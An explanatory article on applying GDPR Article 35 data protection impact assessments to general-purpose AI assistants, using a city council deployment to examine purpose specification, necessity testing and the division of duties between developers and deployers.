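# Can data protection impact assessments evaluate deployments of general-purpose AI?

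## What is a data protection impact assessment, and why is a general-purpose model a hard case for it?

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written study that an organisation makes before it starts to use personal data in a risky way. The organisation describes what it plans to do with the data, why it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will protect them. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a DPIA for processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing, searching, sharing and deleting it. The United Kingdom kept a near-identical law, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU, so British organisations have the same duty.

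The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must carry out the assessment. A controller often hires a processor, such as a cloud supplier, which handles the data on its behalf and must help with the assessment. The data subjects are the people the data are about, and they may never have used the organisation's software or heard of it. A public regulator called a supervisory authority enforces the rules in each country. France's is the CNIL and the UK's is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

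Under a 1995 directive, European organisations had to notify regulators before most data processing, and regulators checked the riskier kinds in advance. These notification duties ended when the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, and controllers have since assessed their own plans (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*). The organisation that wants to go ahead with the processing therefore also rates its risks. The football club FC Barcelona, for example, rated 14 of 17 risks as low and was still fined under Article 35.

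An assessor has to know what the data are for, which is easy enough with most software but difficult with general-purpose AI models. Such a model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies build it into many products, including chatbots and office assistants that accept whatever request a user types. An organisation that buys one of these assistants knows who supplied it, where the data go and who can log in, but not what its staff will ask for.

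### When the law requires an assessment

Article 35(1) sets a general test. A controller must carry out a DPIA where a type of processing, in particular one that uses new technologies, is likely to result in a high risk, taking into account its nature, scope, context and purposes. Purpose therefore matters even to the question of whether a DPIA is due. Article 35(3) names three situations that always meet the test:

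- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
- large-scale processing of criminal records or of "special categories" of data, such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

Outside those cases the controller must judge for itself, with the help of a checklist. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU regulators, adopted the final version in October 2017. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the checklist on the board's first day in May 2018. It has nine criteria:

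- evaluation or scoring of people;
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- systematic monitoring of people;
- data that are sensitive or very personal;
- processing on a large scale;
- the matching or combination of separate datasets;
- data about vulnerable people, among them children and employees;
- innovative use of technology;
- processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service.

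Processing that meets two of these criteria will usually need a DPIA, and sometimes one is enough. A controller that decides against a DPIA when its processing meets two should write down its reasons. Each national authority also has to publish its own list of processing that needs a DPIA, and may publish a list of exempt processing. The ICO's list names AI as an innovative technology, and the ICO expects a DPIA when a new use of AI meets any one of the other European criteria.

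General assistants usually meet this threshold easily. An office chatbot may no longer count as innovative in late 2026, but it handles the data of employees, whom regulators treat as vulnerable because they depend on their employer. The scale of the rollout or the sensitivity of the files will usually meet a second criterion.

### The four contents and the duties that follow

Article 35(7) lists the minimum contents of a DPIA. The controller must systematically describe the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest it relies on. It must assess necessity and proportionality, that is, whether the processing is needed to achieve those purposes and whether its benefits justify its effects on people. It must also assess the risks to data subjects and set out the safeguards that address them. If the controller has a data protection officer, an in-house adviser on data protection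 law, it must seek that person's advice. It must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate".

One DPIA may cover a set of similar processing operations that present similar high risks. The Working Party's guidelines give the example of a railway operator that assesses the video surveillance in all its stations together. Every use of a general assistant runs on the same software, but one DPIA can cover several uses only if their risks are also similar. A council officer who drafts a notice about bin collections and a colleague who summarises a child protection file may use the same assistant, but the risks to the people in those documents have little in common.

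Article 35(11) also requires the controller to review the assessment at least when the risk changes. In an ordinary system, the risk tends to change when the controller alters something. With a general assistant, the supplier can replace the underlying model or switch on a new feature, and staff can find a new use for it in an afternoon, without anyone in the controller's legal team deciding anything.

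Finally, the DPIA determines whether the regulator gets involved. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controller has accounted for its planned safeguards. If it is still high, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the supervisory authority before starting. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in complex cases. A controller that skips a required DPIA or consultation can be fined up to 10 million euros, or 2% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover if that is more. National law can also require consultation for tasks in the public interest, whatever the residual risk. Otherwise, whether the regulator hears about the project depends on the controller's own estimate of the risk.

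The EU's AI Act adds a separate fundamental rights impact assessment for certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission is seeking comments on a draft form for it, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

### The EDPB's template and the pending amendments

The GDPR prescribes no format for a DPIA, so national regulators issued their own guidance. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is an attempt at a common European form. The board adopted it on 10 March 2026 and released it on 14 April, together with a guide to each field, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026). The form is optional, and controllers that use it may rate risks by any method, according to the EDPB's press release, *Enhancing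 compliance and consistency* (2026).

The template is still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 9 June 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, a note by the Irish law firm written after the deadline, describes the EDPB as still reviewing the replies and mentions concerns that the template does not suit every case. The EDPB expects national authorities to adopt the final template as their only one, or as a "meta-template" with which their own forms must be compatible.

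Amendments to the GDPR could give the form more weight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several EU digital laws. It would replace the national lists of processing that needs a DPIA with a single EU list, make a list of exempt processing compulsory, and add a common template and methodology. Under the Commission's proposal, the EDPB would draft all of these and the Commission would adopt them. Member states preferred to leave the work to the EDPB in their June 2026 draft position, published in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under that draft, the EDPB would publish the lists, template and methodology within nine months of the new rules' start and review them at least every three years. The Commission could still make the template legally binding through an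 implementing act. Matheson, another Irish firm, advises controllers in *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* to compare their own forms with the template now, since its use may become mandatory.

The June draft does not change the general test in Article 35(1), the three statutory cases or the four minimum contents, so the problem that general-purpose models pose will remain even if the draft passes. Member states announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the June wording on DPIAs may have changed by then. Talks with the European Parliament can begin once it has its own position, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, by the count in GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. On 17 November, the German news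 site netzpolitik.org, in its *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage, still described the GDPR changes as planned. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 35 applies. Neither the template nor the Omnibus applies to UK controllers.

### From the purpose to the decision

To see how the template works, suppose a private company wants to check its monthly payroll for fraud. A program compares each payment with the staff register, using five fixed fields: employee number, name, bank account, contracted hours and amount paid. It marks each payment as suspicious or not, and an auditor reviews the suspicious ones. The processing combines two datasets and concerns employees, so it meets two of the nine criteria, and the company carries out a DPIA.

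After some administrative entries (the controller, its processors, the launch date, the reasons for the DPIA), the company describes the processing. The template lists the personal data before the purposes, but in the purposes table the company must state which data each purpose involves and justify them. The only purpose here is to find fraudulent salary payments, and each of the five fields plainly serves it. The company leaves out home addresses because they do not. It then states whether it will reuse the data for anything else and describes how the data move from collection to deletion.

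The legal analysis comes next. The GDPR allows processing only on one of six legal grounds, and the EDPB wants a separate analysis for each purpose, including secondary uses. The company would probably rely on its legitimate interest in preventing theft, which it must weigh against its employees' interests. If the data included special categories, it would also need one of the exceptions in Article 9. The company explains why it needs each item of data, sets a retention period for it, and sets a quality standard, perhaps a maximum share of false alarms. It also lists the safeguards it has already decided on and marks each as planned, partially implemented or implemented.

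The company can now assess necessity and proportionality. To show necessity, it must produce evidence that the check works and that no less intrusive method would do. It can run the program on old payrolls that contain known frauds and compare the results with those of random audits. Only if the check is necessary does the company go on to proportionality, where it weighs the benefits against the effects on employees.

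The company then assesses the risks. The EDPB has controllers list separately the threats that exist even when everything works as planned and those that arise when something goes wrong. The company turns these into specific risks, such as an honest employee coming under suspicion because a spouse shares the same bank account. It rates the likelihood and severity of each, usually on a scale of two to five levels. This first rating, which the EDPB calls the "inherent" risk, already takes the planned safeguards into account. If a risk is too high, the company adds a measure to reduce it and rates the risk again to get the residual risk.

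The company records the advice of its data protection officer and the views of employees or their representatives, or explains why it did not seek those views. It then decides whether to abandon the processing, approve it, approve it on stated conditions, or consult the supervisory authority.

Most of the later entries depend on earlier ones. The decision depends on the residual risk, which depends on the first risk rating and the added measures. The ratings depend on the threats, and the EDPB explains that these come mainly from the data, the purpose, and the nature, scope and context of the processing. Necessity can only be judged against a purpose. A vague purpose therefore weakens the legal basis, the necessity test, the risk ratings and finally the decision. A few fields, such as encryption, access controls and the contract with a processor, look much the same whatever the data are for.

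### Models, products and the organisations responsible for them

A model is the trained component that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A product combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters, and often a connection to email or files, so that people can use it. The AI Act calls such a product an AI system. A general assistant is a product that is built on a general-purpose model and accepts open-ended requests.

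The AI Act and the GDPR divide responsibility differently. Under the AI Act, a provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. An organisation that gives its staff an assistant is a deployer and will normally be the controller for the personal data they process with it. The supplier is a provider and will often be a processor when it handles that organisation's files on instruction. If the supplier also uses the conversations to improve its own products, it is a controller for that use. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

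As of December 2026, general assistants draft and translate text, summarise long documents, answer questions about a collection of files, interpret images and recordings, and write and run computer code. Many can also work as agents that take a goal from a user, plan the steps, search mailboxes and databases, fill in forms, send messages and check the results, sometimes for hours without help. Users type or speak their requests in ordinary language and need no technical skill. The answers are often good but sometimes wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

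### A city council with a general assistant

Suppose a city council gives a general-purpose AI assistant to 2,000 staff in planning, housing, schools, social care, local tax and human resources. The assistant sits alongside their email and word processor, and it can search and read any file that the person using it has permission to open. An outside supplier runs the assistant on its own servers. The council clearly has to carry out a DPIA, because it holds data on thousands of people, many of them vulnerable, and its social care files alone contain a lot of health data.

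Its data protection officer opens the same template that the company used for its payroll check.

| Template field | Payroll fraud check | Council's assistant, before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, processors, launch date | Known | Known |
| Personal data | Five fixed fields | The file stores are known; what staff will type or retrieve is not |
| Purposes | One | A general phrase, or a forecast of likely uses |
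| Systems, storage, access rights | Known | Known |
| Legal basis | One, with one balancing exercise | Depends on each use |
| Exception for special categories | Not needed | Needed, but which one depends on the use |
| Retention | One period | Can be set for conversations and logs; harder for copies that staff make |
| Data quality | A maximum share of false alarms | No single measure of a good answer |
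| Security, processor contract, transfers abroad | Can be completed | Can be completed |
| Necessity and proportionality | Testable on past payrolls | No defined result to test against |
| Risk ratings | Can be completed | Possible for leaks and excessive access; guesswork for most uses |

The council can complete the fields about how the system is set up. It knows the supplier and sub-processors, where the servers are, how long conversations stay in the logs, and who can open which folder. This is useful, because some of the worst risks come from the setup. Old permissions may let a housing clerk open personnel files that nobody in the housing office has thought to look for, and an assistant that searches everything at once could show them in answer to an innocent question. The council can find and fix such permissions before launch without knowing what staff will ask.

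The purposes table is the first difficulty. "Helping staff with their work" is true, but it would be equally true of email or a telephone, so it is too broad to show which data are necessary. The CNIL accepts that developers of general-purpose models may describe a purpose by the type of model and its capabilities, but the council is using a product on real residents' files and must give its own reasons for doing so. It could survey its departments and list twenty likely uses. The list would help, but it would be a forecast, and staff could use the product in ways not listed without anyone's approval.

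On the same morning, a planner might ask the council's assistant to shorten a committee report, which involves hardly any personal data. A social worker might ask it for a summary of six years of notes on a family before a court hearing. Those notes involve health data and children, and a missing sentence in the summary could affect where a child lives. A personnel officer might ask it which three of forty applicants look strongest. That is a form of scoring, and recruitment is one of the areas in which the AI Act classes systems as high-risk. The three requests differ in their legal basis, in the alternatives a necessity test would consider, and a great deal in how severe the harm could be. A single rating for the assistant would be too high for the planner's request or too low for the social worker's.

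The council could limit the deployment by starting with one department, blocking the assistant's access to the social care files or forbidding its use in recruitment. Each restriction would make a few more fields possible to complete, but the council would lose some of what it paid for and would have to check whether staff followed the rules.

The template has a field for what the controller has left out of the assessment and why. The council could truthfully enter "uses that we did not foresee" there. It would still have to choose one of the four decisions on the last page, and approval means stating that the residual risks are acceptable, including the risks of uses it has not assessed.

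## Can a general-purpose model have a purpose specific enough to assess?

The council's trouble with the purposes table is one instance of a general argument against using DPIAs for general-purpose AI. The argument has five steps:

1. Article 35 requires a controller to judge whether processing is necessary in relation to its purposes.
2. The controller of a general assistant can state only a broad purpose, such as "helping staff with their work".
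3. A purpose as broad as that rules out no use of data, because almost any file could help some member of staff with some task.
4. The necessity test therefore cannot fail.
5. An assessor learns nothing from a test that cannot fail.

If the argument holds, every organisation using the same assistant could write the same necessity analysis, whatever its plans. Proportionality would also be harder to assess, because a controller cannot say how much benefit it expects without saying what it wants from the data.

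Regulators mostly agree that the test cannot work with a broad purpose, but they think the controller can state a narrower one. Developers tend to think the controller cannot, and they ask for a more generous reading of the law. Two academics in Germany instead propose new legislation that would require developers to set a purpose for each model and keep to it.

### Why almost any use of data passes

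In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) explained that an assessor tests necessity by asking whether the processing will achieve its purpose and whether a less intrusive way of achieving it exists. The EDPB was writing about controllers that rely on a legitimate interest, whereas a council will usually rely on its public tasks. The same questions apply to public bodies, though. One of the court cases behind the method concerned a German state register of foreign residents.

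If the purpose is "helping staff with their work", processing any work file can be said to achieve it. The breadth of the purpose also undermines the question of whether there is a less intrusive way to achieve it. A translation tool with no access to the council's files is less intrusive than the assistant, but it cannot summarise a planning application. A search function for the planning department cannot draft a letter. Every narrower tool helps staff with less of their work, so the assistant always serves the stated purpose better.

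The opinion quotes two advocates general (advisers to the EU's Court of Justice) whose statements count against this result. In the case about the register, Advocate General Maduro wrote that the alternative need not be the best one and that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". In a case about Meta, Advocate General Rantos wrote that processing is not necessary merely because the controller finds it useful. These limits are sensible, but an assessor can apply them only after deciding what the alternative has to do adequately, and "helping staff with their work" doesn't specify that.

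Step 3 of the argument is slightly too strong, because even the council's vague phrase rules out some uses. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's rent arrears out of curiosity is not doing council work, and a supplier that uses the council's files to improve its own products is not helping the council's staff. But no controller would list the clerk's search in a DPIA as a planned use, and the uses that controllers would propose hardly ever fail the test.

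### What developers have to write down

The CNIL, the French data protection regulator, has answered most directly the objection that nobody can define a purpose for a model that may develop unexpected abilities. In *AI system development* (2026), a summary of its recommendations to developers, it says that they must adapt the purpose requirement to AI but cannot drop it.

The CNIL's requirements for defining a purpose depend on how much a developer knows about its system's eventual use. A developer that knows how its system will be used can state that use as the purpose of both development and deployment. Scientific researchers may start with a looser objective and add detail as the project advances. The developer of a general-purpose system cannot give its purpose as "the development and improvement of an AI system", which the CNIL considers too broad. It must name the type of system, such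 as a large language model or a generator of images or computer code, and the functions and capabilities that are technically feasible.

As good practice, the CNIL suggests that the developer also state:

- the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk;
- the functions that it has excluded by design;
- the conditions of use, including known use cases and whether it will sell the system, publish the model openly or offer access over the internet.

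The CNIL had described this approach a year earlier, in the CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025), as a flexible application of the purpose rule.

This reply works only if some data can fail a necessity test against a purpose in the CNIL's form. Suppose a company wants to train "a large language model that can write, summarise and translate text and answer questions". That purpose rules out photographs, voice recordings and location histories, which would do little for a text-only model. It rules out little text, though, because a post on a health forum is also an example of written French.

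The company can also test whether it needs particular data. The CNIL recommends a small pilot study to check design choices, and suggests that companies scraping websites consider excluding especially sensitive ones, such as health forums, by default. The company could train one small model with the forum posts and another without them, then compare how well the two models translate and summarise. If they perform equally well, the posts were not necessary. The company could not run this comparison if its stated purpose were "the development and improvement of an AI system", because it would not know which abilities to measure.

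So the CNIL's minimum defeats the argument as it applies to training data, but only narrowly. A list of functions mostly shows what the model can do. The exclusions and riskiest capabilities, which the CNIL recommends listing but does not require, show what the developer has ruled out or should worry about. If a company excludes answering questions about private individuals, for example, it has one less reason to keep their names in the training data.

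In the 2024 opinion, the EDPB similarly says that regulators should expect "a certain degree of detail" about the type of model, its expected functions and any context the developer already knows. The developer should know, for example, whether it will use the model internally or sell it, and whether its aims are mainly commercial or research-related. The EDPB thinks that some of the context of deployment should be clear even before anyone can name the final use.

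In its opinion, the EDPB distinguishes a controller's interest, which is the broader benefit it seeks, from the purpose of the processing, which the controller must still specify. The EDPB lists "developing the service of a conversational agent to assist users" among its examples of what may be a legitimate interest, and the supplier of an assistant could mistake this for approval of a very general purpose. It also advises that the more precisely a controller defines its interest in light of the purpose, the easier it is to weigh the benefits against the risks.

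The opinion has limits as a guide to DPIAs. The EDPB excluded DPIAs from its scope, along with the question of when a new purpose is compatible with an old one, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, counted "case by case" 16 times in the opinion and "may" or "might" 161 times. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, he expects national regulators to reach different answers as a result.

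### From the model to the product

The French recommendations cover only development, which ends when the system goes into use. The UK and Dutch regulators have also commented on deployment.

In February 2024, the ICO consulted on this question in its *Generative AI second call for evidence*. It came close to making the necessity argument, saying that a developer that gives its purpose as "developing a generative AI model" will struggle to show why it needs particular types of personal data or how its interests outweigh those of the people concerned. The ICO wants the purpose to make sense to the developer, the people whose data was used in training, the people whose data the finished product handles, and the ICO itself.

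The ICO treats collecting data from the web, developing a model from the data, and developing an application on top of the model as separate stages, each with its own purpose. It accepts that the early purposes are harder to define, but it still expects developers to consider what the model will be able to do and what products could result. It expects the purpose to become more specific as the model gets closer to use.

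It is reasonable to expect many products built on a general-purpose model to have a specific purpose. A company that builds a tool to answer customers' emails can say which emails, which customers and what counts as a good answer, even if the underlying model could also write poetry. General assistants are the exception. The ICO's list of products that one model can support includes a "general-purpose application" that can do all the other tasks on the list. The purpose of such an application is no narrower at deployment than at training, unless the organisation using the product narrows it. Regulators do not insist on a single narrow use, and the ICO has accepted four stated purposes for My AI, the general chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat.

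The ICO received 46 responses to its consultation. It reports that 12 respondents, or 75%, agreed with its analysis, a percentage that matches the 16 who used its survey form rather than all 46. The ICO kept its position in the chapter *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* of its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI*, published in December 2024. Respondents of every kind had asked for examples of a sufficiently specific purpose for training, and the ICO said it would consider adding some to its next guidance on AI.

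In its consultation draft *Moving forward responsibly* (2025), the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, places the duty to specify a purpose on every organisation along the chain. It asks developers for at least some context about the model's use, such as its functions or whether they intend to distribute it. Organisations that fine-tune an existing model, training it further on a smaller dataset, can usually be more precise. Deployers must also determine their purposes before they process personal data, and must inform the people concerned. The regulator says deployers will usually have a direct relationship with those people, so they cannot use the GDPR's exception for cases where informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

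This last duty gives the council a practical check on its wording. If the council cannot explain the purpose in a letter to residents, it probably cannot assess it either. For example, residents told that the council uses their data "to help staff with their work" would not learn what happens to their files.

The draft says only that a deployer's purposes depend on the type of application, and it gives no example of a purpose for an assistant that does many things. In a February 2026 vision paper, the regulator has since promised a legal analysis of how the GDPR applies to developing and using generative AI (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). It issued new guidance in July, according to MLex's *GDPR obligations for gen-AI developers highlighted by Dutch data watchdog* (2026).

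### Loosening the rule or tightening it

Developers and some law firms told the ICO that open-ended uses make it hard to be explicit about purposes at the development stage. On this view, a company that writes payroll software knows what the software is for, but other organisations will choose the uses of a general-purpose model later, so its developer is not hiding anything by declining to list them. If a regulator insists on a list, the developer can either invent one, which helps nobody, or write a real one that then restricts its customers to those uses.

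Some financial firms that use AI raised the second possibility with the ICO. They feared that purposes fixed during development would limit their choice of uses and block beneficial ones. Technology trade bodies objected to a rigid line between development and deployment because a model may keep learning from its use, and others worried that stating a detailed purpose would reveal product plans to competitors. In Germany, the KI Bundesverband's *Anpassung des Datenschutzrechtes an technologische Weiterentwicklungen* (2026), an entry by the AI industry association in the federal parliament's lobbying register, calls for data protection law to keep up with AI developments so that it does not hold back fast-growing start-ups.

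Some civil society groups agreed with the developers that nobody can define a specific purpose when training a general-purpose model, but they thought this difficulty counted against the training and did not ask for a looser rule. Some academic work supports their shared premise. In *Generative AI and data protection*, Ruschemeier (2025) argues that data protection depends on context, including who processes which data and why, while language models cover a wide range of purposes and settings. Once many outside organisations can use a model through an interface, she writes, it becomes difficult or even impossible to ensure that its uses are compatible with the purposes the data were originally collected for.

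The industry argument is much stronger for training than for deployment. The council did not make the model and does not need to predict what the rest of the world will do with it. It knows its budget, its departments and presumably its reason for buying the product. The argument is still right that staff will find good uses that no manager foresaw. The GDPR does not forbid these uses, but the council would have to assess them as they appear instead of treating its original stated purpose as permission.

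In a January 2024 preprint, *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose a stricter rule, that purpose limits should apply to models as well as data. In their example, a university hospital trains a model on the voices of psychiatric patients, with the patients' agreement, to help diagnose depression and anxiety. Both the recordings and the finished model are anonymous. The hospital then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on recordings of people who phone to apply for a policy.

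The GDPR does not stop the sale, because it does not cover anonymous data. It does cover the scoring of each applicant, but an applicant who refuses consent may not get the insurance. The applicants at risk are also different people from the patients whose voices trained the model, so the patients' rights over their own data do not protect the applicants.

Under the proposed rule, an organisation could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. A corresponding rule for datasets would require anyone who trains a model on anonymised data to prove what those data were originally for. The hospital's model could therefore never become an insurance tool, even as a component of a larger model. *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024), the updated German version, is slightly less strict. It would require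 the model's purposes to be compatible with those of the original collection, and developers would have to state them in advance for the model's whole life.

To enforce the rule, they would require anyone who trains or reuses a model to check the origin and purpose of the data, and to assess in advance how others might reuse the model, including in unintended ways. If that assessment revealed a high-risk use, the model would have to be registered with a central authority, which would keep a public database. A developer that wanted to release such a model openly would have to wait for the authority's decision. The authority could instead require "hosted access", where outsiders send requests to the model on the developer's servers but never receive a copy.

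Researchers may object that the rule would prevent unexpected discoveries, which are a major reason to work with large datasets. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that patients will volunteer their data more readily if they know that nobody can use the results against others. Supporters of open-source AI may object that the rule would end free publication. The two answer that developers could still publish models, but users would have to keep to the stated purposes. That would be hard to enforce, since a developer has little control over a file that thousands of people have downloaded, which is presumably why the proposal includes hosted access.

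General-purpose models raise a more basic problem because they have no obvious purpose to depart from. The hospital's model does have one, so using it for insurance is clearly a departure. A language model is trained on web pages written by people who were selling bicycles, arguing about football or asking for medical advice. A strict reading of the rule would forbid nearly every use of such a model, while a loose reading would let the developer register "generating text" as the purpose, so that no later use that produced text would breach the rule.

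Their advance assessment does not solve this, because a general-purpose model could always be used in recruitment or credit scoring and so would nearly always need registration. Registration would give the public a useful record of such models, but the purpose rule would restrict them only if the authority refused broad purposes. The proposal therefore depends, like the regulators' replies, on developers being able to state a narrower purpose. EU legislators have not adopted the rule, and they accepted general-purpose models as a separate category in the AI Act.

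### Three purposes for the council's assistant

The regulators' replies can be tried out on the council. The Dutch government's *Verantwoorde inzet van generatieve AI* (2025), its guidance on generative AI for public bodies, makes defining the purpose and the areas of use the first practical step, and the council could begin in the same way. Suppose its data protection officer drafts three versions of the purpose:

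- **General phrase:** helping staff with their work.
- **List of functions:** drafting, translating, summarising and searching documents that the member of staff may already open, for council business, but not scoring or ranking people.
- **Single task:** giving social workers a first summary of a family's case notes before a court hearing, which the social worker then checks against the notes.

The list of functions follows the CNIL's advice to developers, including its suggestion about exclusions. The officer then asks the same questions about each version.

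| | General phrase | List of functions | Single task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which alternatives could the council compare? | None in a meaningful way, since there is no defined result | A translation tool with no access to files; an assistant that sees only what the user uploads; the existing search function | The social worker's own summary; a timeline from the case system; a summary of only the notes since the last hearing |
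| Which data could it exclude? | Nothing that staff use at work | Files closed to the user; audio and video recordings | Other families' files; email; personnel records |
| Which use would be a breach? | Private use, such as looking up a neighbour | Ranking job applicants | Recommending where a child should live; filing an unchecked summary |

The list of functions makes it possible to apply the necessity test. If a translation tool that cannot see the council's files translates letters adequately, staff who need only translation do not need an assistant with file access, and the council could switch that access off for them. The exclusion also settles one of the hard cases from the first morning, because the personnel officer who asks for the three strongest applicants is now breaking a written rule.

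The list of functions does not resolve the other hard case. The planner's committee report and the social worker's case notes are both documents that the user may open and wants summarised, so the list treats the two requests alike even though the stakes differ. The CNIL's formula suits developers because the functions they want a model to have partly determine which training data they need. The council, however, already holds its data for other reasons. It most needs to distinguish between the people an answer could affect, and a list of functions contains little information about them.

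Because the assistant has a single task, the council can test it properly. The council could take closed cases and ask experienced social workers to mark the facts that mattered in court. It could then count how many of those facts are missing from the assistant's summaries and from summaries a colleague wrote by hand in the usual time. It could repeat the test with only the notes since the last hearing. If the shorter notes worked as well, the older ones would not be necessary for this purpose. If the assistant missed more than the colleague and the social worker's check did not catch the gaps, the council would have evidence against the plan. The payroll company could get the same kind of result from its old payrolls.

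But the council would have to write a purpose for every task and forbid everything else, including the planner's harmless request. With 2,000 staff, it would either spend years assessing tasks or find staff ignoring its rules. It could combine the two versions, using the list of functions for documents that contain little personal data and separate purposes for tasks that involve sensitive files or could affect someone's rights. It would then have to sort its files and tasks into those groups, which is laborious but doesn't require predicting every request.

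The five-step argument goes wrong here because a council that cannot list every use is not limited to stating a broad purpose. Even if it cannot foresee every good use of an assistant, it can name some uses that it will not allow, and each exclusion narrows the purpose. The argument still holds for uses that are neither permitted nor excluded, because the council has no basis for saying that the processing is necessary for them.

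An exclusion also has to work in practice. The CNIL uses the phrase "excluded by design" for developers, meaning that the restriction is part of the system. So far, the council's rule against ranking applicants exists only in a document. To enforce it, the council could block the assistant from the recruitment folders or check a sample of requests for signs of scoring. But staff can still paste applications into the chat window, and if the council cannot build a filter that recognises ranking requests, the supplier has to provide one.

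## Who should carry out the assessment, the developer or the organisation using the model?

Article 35 places the duty to assess on the controller, but a general-purpose model usually has several controllers over its life, and each knows only some of the facts. Besides a filter for ranking requests, the council needs outside information about what personal data went into the model, whether the model can repeat that data, and how often its summaries leave something out. The supplier has never read the council's social care files.

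### The French division of labour

The CNIL's *Carrying out an data protection impact assessment if necessary* (2024), a guidance sheet for developers, gives the most detailed answer. The CNIL considers that anyone who uses personal data to develop a general-purpose system needs a DPIA, because in most cases nobody can list all the system's uses. Although the AI Act does not class such systems as high-risk by default, the CNIL thinks their later uses could harm the people whose data the developer trained on, or the people affected when others use the system.

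How much the developer must assess depends on what it knows:

- If it knows the intended use and will run the system itself, the CNIL recommends one DPIA for both development and deployment.
- If it knows the use but a customer will run the system, it can draft a model DPIA for the customer, who must still carry out its own.
- If it does not know the use, it can assess only the development phase.

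In the last case, which covers most general-purpose models, the organisation that deploys the system decides whether its processing needs a DPIA. If it has several purposes, it can write one general assessment and adapt it to each use. In its 2026 summary, the CNIL adds that the developer should share its DPIA with the system's users to help them with theirs.

A developer can study some deployment risks without knowing who its customers will be, so a DPIA required because of future uses need not leave those uses out entirely. The CNIL's list of risks for developers includes false content about real people and worse performance for some groups, and a developer can measure both in a laboratory. But it cannot tell how often they will occur in a particular office, or how much harm they will do there.

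The CNIL's *Public consultation* (2024) summarises 43 responses to its draft guidance. Some respondents questioned the split between the development and deployment phases. The CNIL conceded that fine-tuning complicates the split, but kept it because the two phases may involve different organisations and affect different people. A company that fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties for the resulting model.

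Others said they could hardly assess a model that another company had trained. The CNIL answered that it was enough to recommend that developers share their DPIAs, as long as those DPIAs are detailed enough for users to judge the risks in their own processing.

An organisation using a model depends on the developer's cooperation to see the developer's DPIA. The GDPR does not require a controller to publish its DPIA or give it to customers. The CNIL describes its recommendations as non-binding, although a controller that departs from them must be able to justify its choice. The CNIL also accepts that a developer may leave business secrets and security details out of a published version. A customer may therefore receive a full assessment, a short summary or nothing.

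### What each side knows

| | Developer or supplier | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knows the sources and what it filtered out | Knows what the developer discloses |
| Memorised personal data | Can test whether the model repeats its training data | Can try some prompts, but has no training data to compare the answers with |
| Filters on answers | Knows the rules and the error rates | Sees refusals, but may not notice omissions |
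| Telemetry (automatic records of how a product runs) | Sees errors and usage across many customers | Can search its own staff's prompts and answers |
| Tasks | Knows what customers in general do | Knows which decisions depend on an answer |
| People affected | Does not know who they are | Knows them, and knows which of them are vulnerable |
| Connected files | Does not know what they contain | Can check the contents and correct the permissions |

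Some risks arise only from the combination of the supplier's design choices and the organisation's use of the model. For example, a supplier's filter might block descriptions of violence and abuse, which is a sensible default for a chatbot. But child protection files are full of such descriptions, and the filter could remove them from a council social worker's summary. The supplier does not know that the council is summarising these files, and the council does not know the filter's rules.

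Memorised data can cause a similar problem. Suppose a council clerk asks the assistant about a resident, and the answer mentions a criminal conviction that is not in the council's files. It may come from an old news story in the training data, or the model may have made it up. The council cannot tell which, and the developer never sees the question. The council and the developer could each honestly rate their own part of the risk as low, and neither DPIA would describe what happened to the resident.

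### How the information can travel

Article 28 of the GDPR is the council's main legal means of getting help and information from the supplier. If the supplier is a processor, its contract must require it to help the controller with DPIAs and prior consultation, taking into account the nature of the processing and the information it has. The supplier must also provide the information needed to show that it meets its duties as a processor, and allow audits. The council can use these rights to find out about storage, access, deletion and security.

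Article 28 is much less useful for questions about training. It covers what the supplier does with the council's data on the council's instructions, whereas the developer trained the model earlier, as a controller and for its own purposes. If the supplier did not train the model, the developer's DPIA would have to pass through the supplier to reach the council, because the council's contract is with the supplier. The council can ask for a contract term that promises this information, but a single council has little bargaining power over a global software company. The AI Act separately requires developers to document their models.

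The EDPB nevertheless expects the controller to describe the full chain of processors and sub-processors (companies that a processor hires in turn). It also counts models and processor contracts among the "assets" a DPIA should list. The council therefore has to record which model it uses, even if it learns little about how the developer made the model.

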